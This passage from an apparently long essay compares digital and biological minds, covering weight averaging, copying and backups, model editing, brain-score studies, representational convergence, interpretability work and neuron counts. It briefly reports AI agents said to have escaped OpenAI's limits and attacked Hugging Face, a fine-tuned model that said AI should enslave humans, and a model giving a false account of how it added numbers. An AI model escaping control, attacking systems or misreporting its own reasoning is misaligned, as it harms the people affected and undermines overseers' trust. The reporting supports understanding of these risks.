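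Pooling of this kind produces nothing that a single learner couldn't. The average of the three slopes is the slope of the average error, so one copy that looked at all three examples before moving would also end up at 0.62. The extra copies only save time, but they save an enormous amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much.

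In a lecture summarised on the site Stellar Moments, Hinton compares this to a university with a thousand courses. A thousand students take one course each and keep sharing their weights, and after a few years they all know all thousand courses. The comparison leaves out how much material each student needs. A child learns to speak fluently from perhaps 100 million words heard by the age of thirteen, around a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3 processed. Pooling partly makes up for how little networks learn from each example.

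People could not pool their learning this way even if a surgeon could adjust every connection in their brains, because averaging only makes sense when the same weight does the same job in every copy. Suppose two networks that read handwriting each have one unit for vertical strokes and one for horizontal strokes, but in swapped positions. Both work well, but if we average their weights, each unit responds weakly to both kinds of stroke. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google averaged pairs of networks trained on handwritten digits. Pairs that had started from different random weights produced a bad network, while pairs that had started from the same weights produced one better than either original.

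Copies of a model with a common origin can train separately for a while and still be combined without harm. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that eight groups of machines could take 500 training steps between exchanges of updates and still produce a language model about as good as if they had exchanged updates at every step.

### Thirteen thousand years of talking

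A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. To pass on the weights at that rate, a person would have to talk without a break for

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 13,000 years. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second, a standard speed in AI data centres, would deliver them in 40 seconds, which makes it about ten billion times faster than speech.

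Hinton has given different figures for digital networks' advantage over people in sharing information, mostly because he assumes networks of different sizes. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said in 2025 that averaging makes digital networks "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, he compares a billion shared bits with about 100 bits in a sentence, a ratio of ten million. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he speaks of a trillion connections and about a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion for the same sentence.

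These figures measure how many bits it takes to store or send a network, not how much the network has learned. A network with a trillion random weights also takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits but has learned nothing. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies and counted how many facts the networks could recall. They found that networks can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. On that estimate, a trillion weights could hold 2 × 10¹² bits of facts, which would take about 1,600 years to say aloud.

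Counting bits also understates how much speech can teach. "The bridge is out" carries very little information by Coupé's measure, but a listener who knows the town will choose another road, warn a neighbour and expect the baker to be late. The listener works out most of this from what they already know. The ten-billion ratio is therefore a reasonable comparison of bandwidth, but it greatly exaggerates the difference in how fast people and networks can teach.

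### What deployed models share

Hinton has described copies of a network as like 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". OhmyNews correctly objects that the AI systems people use don't work like that. A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so if one instance finds a way to fix a bug, the other instances don't learn it.

A company can, however, collect records of Monday's work, train the model on them and replace the weights behind every instance at once. This is still pooled learning, but with a delay of weeks or months. Genewein and colleagues also warn that training on recorded behaviour may not be enough for a model to learn how to make decisions. Suppose the records show experts who knew which of two doors hid a prize and always opened that door. A model trained on those records may open a door at random and then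 confidently predict that the prize is behind it, because the opened door always had the prize in its training data.

In the meantime, instances communicate mainly through text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits per token, so at 100 tokens a second it sends no more than about 1,700 bits a second. That is about 40 times the rate of speech but far below ten billion bits a second. One instance can read what hundreds of others write, but it still has to interpret their words, as a person would.

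AI agents can do a lot of coordination through text, without averaging any weights. In an interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton said people used to dismiss as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". His comment came after AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

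### Copies, backups and pauses

A table by Genewein and colleagues lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Digital intelligence can take in and give out information faster, process it faster, and hold more of it. It can also share experience at high bandwidth, including by averaging weight changes. The other two advantages depend on separating software from hardware.

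Genewein and colleagues describe two such properties, substrate independence and lossless replication. Substrate independence means that an AI system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running, and can spread its parts across several kinds of machine. Lossless replication means that engineers can copy both a system's code and the state of its memory. Genewein and colleagues compare the code to DNA and the memory to the experiences of a lifetime. Identical twins share only the DNA. A company could spend months training one instance as a specialist in tax law, then start ten thousand copies and halt most of them a month later, whereas every human tax lawyer has to be trained individually.

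OhmyNews points out that such copies may not behave identically. Different chips and software versions round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change which word a copy chooses, after which two conversations diverge. This matters to anyone who needs to reproduce a result, but much less for copying skills, since ten thousand tax lawyers needn't choose the same words.

A bigger problem with copies is that they share their mistakes. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single judge. Real instances fall somewhere in between, because the random choice of words varies their answers. Voting can remove errors due to chance, but not a false belief in the weights, which every copy has. Different models also share mistakes to some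 extent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

If an instance picks up a bad habit or pursues an approach that fails, engineers can restore it from a backup and try something else. They can also run the same starting state through a hundred versions of a situation to see which details change its behavior, which no psychologist can do with a person. However, a backup restores only the mind. If the instance has sent an email or deleted a customer's records, restoring it doesn't recall the email or recover the records.

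A simpler option is to suspend an AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest halting one for a long voyage to the edge of the solar system, so that it would arrive with no sense of the years in between. Its information would be out of date, and it would need time to catch up.

All of this takes extra energy in digital systems. An instance can move between machines only because every machine does the arithmetic to the same standard, and that exactness uses power. Genewein and colleagues concede that analog computation could be more efficient in principle. At present, designers largely have to choose between easy copying and low energy use, though this is an engineering limit that more efficient digital chips would ease.

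### Editing a mind directly

Their table has no entry for editing, but the same facts make it possible. The weights are numbers in a file, and an engineer can overwrite them. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed one layer of a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Their method treats a layer as a store that turns one pattern of activity into another. Let k be the pattern that stands for the Eiffel Tower, W the layer's grid of weights, and Wk the output, which leads the model to answer "Paris". To get a different output v, which leads to "Rome", an editor can replace W with

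W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This is a simplified version of their formula. It guarantees that W′k = v. The side effects come from every other pattern j, whose output shifts by

(v − Wk) × (k · j)/(k · k)

If pattern k is (1, 0) and pattern j is (0.6, 0.8), then j receives 60% of a change meant for k alone. The edit leaves j untouched only if the two patterns are at right angles. Meng and colleagues chose their change to disturb other patterns as little as possible, but when a layer holds more facts than it has dimensions, the patterns for those facts can't all be at right angles to each other.

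In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models also often failed to infer what follows from a new fact. A person, by contrast, who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would know to go to Italy instead of France to see it. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits one after another. The models forgot a little with each edit at first, then abruptly stopped working properly.

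Further training can be a blunter way to edit a model, with stranger results. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. Most of this research used models that are now old, and newer methods may have fewer side effects. Even so, engineers are still far from being able to change any belief they choose. They can change any weight, but they don't yet know what most of the weights do.

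### Narrow channels and rich abstractions

Neil Lawrence measures the slowness of communication with what he calls an embodiment factor, which Genewein and colleagues define as the ratio of a system's internal processing to its rate of input and output. For our own rough comparison, suppose the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. At 39 bits of speech a second, that is about 26 trillion operations for every bit spoken. An AI chip that performs the same number of operations a second and has a 400-gigabit-per-second link performs 2,500 per bit.

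A person can therefore do a great deal of thinking about each word. If a colleague puts down the phone and says "He's done it again", those four words are useful only to someone with a good model of the colleague, the man on the phone and what he did last time. A machine that can send the whole recording needs such models less. If Lawrence is right that the narrow channel forces people to build them, the bandwidth that Hinton counts as an advantage could leave digital minds with poorer models of this kind.

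Having few connections can also force a mind to compress, as a narrow channel does. In the Hobart lecture, as Stellar Moments summarises it, Hinton claims that GPT-5 holds thousands of times more knowledge than a person does, with only about 1% as many connections as a brain has. (OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so the percentage is a guess.) He argues that a network has to find deep similarities between things that look different to fit so much into so few connections. He once asked GPT-4, without web access, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that both are chain reactions that run at very different speeds and energies.

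That is a single anecdote, and the comparison may well have been in the training data, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A network without the capacity to memorise everything has to learn patterns, however fast its connection to other machines is. Lawrence's argument is stronger when applied to models of other people. A copy that can hand over its whole state to another copy doesn't have to work out what the other already knows, so it gets less practice at a skill people use in every conversation.

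### Better equipment or a new arrangement of mind

Hinton now regularly describes AI systems as "alien beings". MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports on a lecture he gave under that title in May 2026, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports him using the phrase again in November. In his Bristol abstract, he finds them alien because they can outlive their hardware and average their weights, but he writes that they "understand language in much the same way as we do".

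This invites the objection that digital minds are merely super-equipped, performing the same mental operations as people but with more memory, faster processors and better communications. On this view, colleagues already pool their knowledge by talking, and copies just do it more easily. Similarly, a newspaper that replaces its messengers with telephones gets its stories sooner, but its reporters think as they did before.

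Bostrom's emulation of a human brain is the best support for the objection. An emulation would be immortal in Hinton's sense. Its owners could copy it, pause it and restore it from a backup, and it would still think exactly as the original person did. So copying and backup alone can't make a mind work differently. Pooled learning also supports the objection, since a thousand copies that average their changes at every step learn what one copy would learn in a thousand times as long.

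Defenders of the objection sometimes challenge their opponents to name a mental operation that machines have and people lack. Averaging weights is the obvious candidate, since people have nothing like it and could not gain it by talking faster. Even if people could speak ten billion times faster, their listeners would still have to understand each sentence, decide whether to believe it and remember it. A copy that receives new weights does none of this. The way digital minds pass on knowledge therefore differs in kind from teaching, if the test is whether more of the same capacity would close the gap.

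The objector can answer that averaging is something a training program does to a mind, much as natural selection acts on a species, and that no instance ever thinks by averaging. This is true of each instance, but if the mind is the whole system of weights, copies and training program, then averaging is part of how it learns, and it has a structure that no person or company has. The dispute therefore depends largely on where one draws the boundary of a mind.

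The new arrangement could also let a group do more in a given time. In a university or a company, knowledge is spread across many people, and nobody may notice that two pieces of it fit together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described thick blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A network trained on both literatures stores both facts in the same weights.

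Storing facts in the same weights doesn't guarantee that the network will connect them. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Later models can sometimes get round this by reasoning in text. Humans can also connect facts from separate sources, as Swanson did using a library.

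Genewein and colleagues imagine several forms that a society of digital minds might take. One is a "super-collective" of nearly identical instances that share knowledge continuously and cooperate closely, which they compare to the Borg in *Star Trek*. Another is a market in which very different specialists compete and trade. It would be hard to get the full benefits of both, because copies can average their weights only while they remain similar. Specialists that had become too different would have to teach one another by example or in words.

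## Whether artificial networks and brains work in the same way

How similar an artificial network and a brain seem depends on which aspect of them is compared. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register and a shopkeeper both add up prices, but with different parts and probably by different steps. Neurons differ from silicon, and language models now solve many of the problems that people do, so the dispute is mostly about whether they use the same steps.

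### Differences in design

Backpropagation adjusts a language model's weights by carrying the error backwards through the layers. Nobody has found a way for a brain to do this exactly. The returning signal would have to be scaled by the strength of each forward connection, but the separate neurons carrying it would have no access to those strengths. Brains seem to adjust each connection mostly according to nearby activity, helped by chemical signals such as dopamine, which rises when things go better than expected.

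The difference between how brains and artificial networks learn may be smaller than it looks. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent a network's errors back through fixed random connections, which a brain could plausibly have, and small networks still learned. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on harder image tasks, so it is still uncertain how much of the brain's learning they can explain.

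Activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token, in one direction, and loops back only through the text the model writes. The cortex itself is full of loops, which seem to help with recognising objects. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues recorded from monkeys that were recognising objects, including some that one-way networks of the time failed to recognise. The monkeys' neurons took about 30 milliseconds longer to settle on those objects, which suggests that activity was looping back through the cortex.

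The brain changes its connections while it works, so a person who learns a colleague's name today can still use it next year. A deployed model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the abilities that researchers are still trying to add.

Artificial networks and brains also learn from different material. A baby who pushes a cup off a table sees the result of her own action, whereas a language model starts with text in which people describe cups falling. This difference is shrinking because models increasingly learn from the results of their own attempts, though mostly in code, mathematics and other settings without a physical body. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often involve artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more.

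### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Systems that learn differently could still arrive at the same steps, and recordings of brain activity offer one way to check. Volunteers listen to a story in a scanner, and researchers run the same words through a language model. They then try to predict the activity in each part of the brain from the numbers in one of the model's layers:

predicted activity = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

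Here h₁ to h_d are the layer's activity values. The researchers fit w₁ to w_d on most of the recording and test the formula on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity in the part used for testing.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict three sets of brain recordings. The best models predicted nearly all of the variation not due to noise, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher. Adjusting for noise can raise the scores a lot. If noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 becomes a score of 75%.

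A high score doesn't require the brain and the model to work through the same steps. The reading of a mercury thermometer, which relies on the expansion of a liquid, predicts that of a digital one, which measures electrical resistance, almost perfectly because both respond to temperature. Similarly, a brain and a language model that process the same story both respond to its words, so each will carry information about how common a word is, what it means and where it comes in the sentence. The fitted formula can pick out whatever information they share.

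Some similarities between artificial networks and brains are trivial. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) points out that even untrained models, with random weights, predict brain activity better than chance. In some recordings, activity ramps up during a sentence, and a model that encodes word positions can predict this ramp without having learned any language.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the steps match, using brain recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. If successive layers corresponded to successive stages of processing in the brain, different layers should have predicted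 different regions best, but the pattern across regions hardly changed from layer to layer.

Yang and colleagues also tried simple word lists, which assign a word the same numbers wherever it appears, so "bank" is represented identically in "river bank" and "savings bank". Models that use context added some information but did not consistently beat the lists, so their scores seem to depend largely on word meanings, which any system that handles language has to represent. Most of the models were small and old by current standards, so newer ones might show a clearer advantage.

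*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies a stricter test, comparing real model activity with decoys, such as the same activity shifted in time so that it no longer matches the words. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a basic baseline, but none also beat the best decoy. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its standard is very demanding. In one of its three main datasets, even one person's brain activity failed to qualify as a match for another's, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from the brain.

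Researchers also lack an agreed standard for what counts as a correct match between a model and the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that neuroscientists don't yet understand the stages of language processing well enough to set one. Brain scores are good evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information, but weak evidence about how either uses it.

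### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

A bolder argument for similarity is that any sufficiently capable learner will end up representing the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. If the hypothesis is right, a superintelligence might represent the world as we do, but more accurately.

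They offer several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world in which certain networks learn to make the similarity of two things equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

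P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. Suppose clouds and rain each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%. By chance they would appear together in only 1%, so the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b) is 4. If every thing had exactly one word and one image, this ratio would be the same in text as in pictures, and both networks would learn the same similarities. But real words and images don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture has quite the content of "I believe in the freedom of speech".

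Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model. They scored agreement as the average share of neighbours that the two models had in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed better agreed more closely with one another.

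Two later studies found faults in the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks provide more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, measured how similar the models appeared, and rescaled the real score:

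corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

where s is the original score and τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is only 0.14. For a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

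Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a collection of only a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement between vision and language remained stable only when the researchers compared proportionally more neighbours as the collection grew, which tests for agreement on broad categories.

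Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point, so missing detail in the text does not fully explain the gap. The networks seem to separate the same broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Agreement rose with language ability but levelled off in recent models, at least when Koepke and colleagues measured that ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

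The dispute has continued into autumn 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the competing measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so a gap between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues may itself have removed the overall trend, because of how it handles the choice of best-matching layers. On this account, the question of convergence on one overall structure is still open. Broad agreement on categories is the safest conclusion for now.

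Even full convergence between networks wouldn't show that they represent the world as it is, or as any intelligent being must, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from matching models, and warns that some of the match may be accidental correlation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a useful test of whether the factors that supposedly make networks converge also make them more similar to brains. But the test has to rely on brain scores, so it shares their problems.

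### Features that people cannot see

Networks that agree with people about broad categories can still use very different evidence to recognise them. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Small changes can do this because they add up. Suppose a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If we raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

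In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks fooled by adversarial images were responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had thought the images exposed a defect that better training would remove. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change to the image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and people may be unable to see it.

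To test this, they altered images so that a trained network put them in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. There were ten classes, so guessing would get 10% right. The new network got 63% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random. In a stricter version, they used the same wrong class for every image from a given class, so the features people could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 44% right. It must have learned from patterns that people don't see but that do distinguish cats from dogs.

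Some adversarial images may still be plain errors. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled a network but were no use for training a new one. Adversarial alterations can also affect people slightly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two subtly altered copies of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy altered to look like a cat to a network, even when the original picture contained no cat. Human vision seems faintly sensitive to some of these patterns, while a network may rely on them heavily.

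### Which mistakes people and networks share

Two systems with the same score may fail on quite different items, which would suggest that they use different methods. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured this with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a network agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, we expect them to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If they agree on 72%, then κ, the agreement above chance as a share of the most possible, is 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks made mistakes much like one another's, even when their designs differed, but that the networks' mistakes overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict.

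One cause was that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. In 2019 Geirhos's group combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard network 22%. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for a far larger network. The narrower gap is a good reason not to assume that every oddity of today's systems is a permanent feature of machine minds.

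Language models share some human mistakes. Many people accept the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, reason worse when the logic conflicts with what is believable. Other mistakes seem less human. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A person with the alphabet written out would do about equally well on both. Later models are better at such ciphers, but the example suggests that training a model to predict text can affect its performance on tasks where the text's probability should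 not matter.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Errors are only indirect evidence of the steps a network takes, but researchers can read every number in the network, so they can also try to trace the steps directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that are easier to interpret, each of which tends to respond to one thing. They then calculated how these units influenced one another, and tested the resulting diagram by suppressing units in the original model to see whether its answer changed as predicted.

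Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the sum. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

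Training helps explain the mismatch. It rewarded the model for correct sums and for text that resembles human explanations of sums, but nothing required the explanation to match the calculation. People also give plausible but mistaken accounts of themselves. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. The model's misreporting of its methods is therefore weak evidence that it is alien, though it is a good reason not to take the model's reports as evidence of how it works.

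The model's method of addition is better evidence of a difference, although it partly resembles human arithmetic. Brain imaging suggests that people also have separate systems for exact and approximate arithmetic, and a person may well use an estimate to check a sum. But few people would get the answer by combining a rough total with a last digit, as the model does. The same study found that the model planned ahead when writing rhyming couplets, as a human poet might. Units for a possible rhyme word became active before it began the second line, and suppressing them led it to write a line with a different ending.

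Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute units can leave out part of what the original network does. One trace also doesn't establish how networks in general solve a problem. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Changes in the networks' design led to different methods, so networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same steps.

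In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported an artificial network with a structure that resembles a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. In his theory, the human mind runs many specialised processes at once, and a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace where all of them can use it. A comparable structure in an artificial network would be a similarity in overall organisation, at a much higher level than individual calculations.

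The weight of the resemblance depends on which parts of the theory it matches. In a standard language model, every layer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, so the design already makes information widely available. A limit on what enters the workspace would be stronger evidence, especially if blocking the workspace impaired tasks that combine several kinds of information but not routine ones. Even a close match would be compatible with the strange method of addition, because two systems can have the same overall organization and still do arithmetic differently.

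### Whether human text keeps models within human concepts

A model can calculate by a method no person would use and still work only with concepts people already have, such as addition. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that there is an "abstraction barrier". He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because an experiencing agent has to connect symbols with the physical world. If he is right, models trained on human writing inherit concepts such as force and causality and can recombine them, but could not have formed them from raw data. Any superhuman performance would then come only from speed and memory.

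To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but a person shut in a library with the same books would surely fail too. People took two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they had telescopes, magnets and many experiments. The thought experiment shows that old text is not enough, but it does not show whether a network with the same instruments and time would do worse than people did. A fairer version would give both the person and the network a laboratory.

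Some evidence also suggests that networks can find new patterns when they learn from something other than text. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and developed ideas that grandmasters lacked. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, and it could tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, which eye doctors had not known was possible. But people gave AlphaZero the exact rules of chess and supplied the labels "male" and "female" for the retinas. In both cases people had chosen the problem, and choosing what is worth explaining is a large part of inventing a concept like force.

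For most of the recent machine-written proofs, it is too early to tell whether they contain new concepts or only very long combinations of old ones, so they are a weaker test than they could be. Mathematics also lacks what Genewein and colleagues call the "embodied bottleneck". New concepts in physics or biology have to be checked against the world, so even a fast thinker would have to wait for experiments to find many of them.

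Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier, if it exists, and that large groups of human-level systems could become superintelligent without crossing it. Such groups would be able to do far more than humans can while using only human concepts. They would not have the entirely new kind of thoughts that some people expect from a superintelligence, but worries about what a superintelligence could do would largely remain.

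### Superintelligence as a phase of neural dynamics

One recent theory would make the difference in workings part of the definition. Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, proposes that a superintelligence is in a distinct dynamical phase, much as ice and water are phases of the same substance. The state x of a mind, natural or artificial, changes according to

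rate of change of x = −G⁻¹(x)∇Φ(x) + R(x)

The term with Φ pulls overall activity back towards a set level, and G determines how sensitive the system is in each direction. R keeps activity circulating. A small disturbance breaks up into patterns called modes, each of which fades at its own rate λ. After five units of time, a mode with a rate of 1 has almost vanished, while one with a rate of 0.01 still has 95% of its strength.

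According to Chae, all the modes of an ordinary stable system fade fairly quickly. A superintelligent system keeps its overall activity under control, but a substantial share of its modes fade very slowly, and this share does not shrink towards zero as the system grows. Chae suggests that these slow modes let a system sustain long trains of thought without becoming rigid or chaotic. The idea has some background in neuroscience, where researchers have long suspected that brains operate near a boundary between order and disorder.

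The evidence for this theory is Chae's own equations and simulations, not measurements that link slow modes to better reasoning in brains or working AI systems. The criterion also seems too easy to satisfy. In the simplest form of circulation Chae describes, a system holds its total activity at a fixed level and otherwise only rotates. Nearly all of its modes are slow, however many dimensions it has, so it would apparently count as superintelligent even if it solved no problems. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure these rates in many networks of different ability and see whether the predicted phase appears and whether performance changes when it does.

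## Whether gradual growth can produce new kinds of ability

If adding more of what a mind already has eventually gives it new kinds of ability, growth alone could produce a superintelligence, without any new principle. People who expect this usually cite the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Both species use sticks to get food, but humans also build telescopes.

### A larger primate brain

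This precedent applies only if the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has tested this by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting how many come from neurons. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that the size of primate brains increases in proportion to their number of neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about ten times as large. In rodents, it is 35 times as large. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as expected for a primate brain of its size, while a rodent brain that size would have only about 12 billion.

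By the same rule, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a gorilla 33 billion. Estimates from fossil skulls rise fairly steadily, from about 30 billion in *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to 62 billion in *Homo erectus* and as many as 90 billion in Neanderthals. Herculano-Houzel thinks that food limited this growth, since each billion neurons uses about six kilocalories a day, and that cooking may have removed the limit. She concludes that the number of neurons might by itself explain human cognitive abilities.

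The counts are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the human figure comes from four men's brains and calculates that the true average could be from 73 to 99 billion neurons. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Even that is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees, so the comparison still holds. But the figures for apes and fossils are predictions from brain size, so they can't be used to confirm the rule.

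Elephants were another problem for the theory. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that people would have more neurons than any other animal, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The theory can still hold if only neurons in the cortex count. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* estimates 12 to 16 billion of these for people and 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants. But this version of the theory is narrower than the original, and the elephant count prompted the change.

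Researchers also disagree about whether the human cortex has the same proportions as an ape's. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports Herculano-Houzel's finding that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, has the same share of neurons in people as in other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats much older figures that put this region at nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. The findings are hard to compare partly because anatomists draw the region's border in different places.

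### Relations between relations

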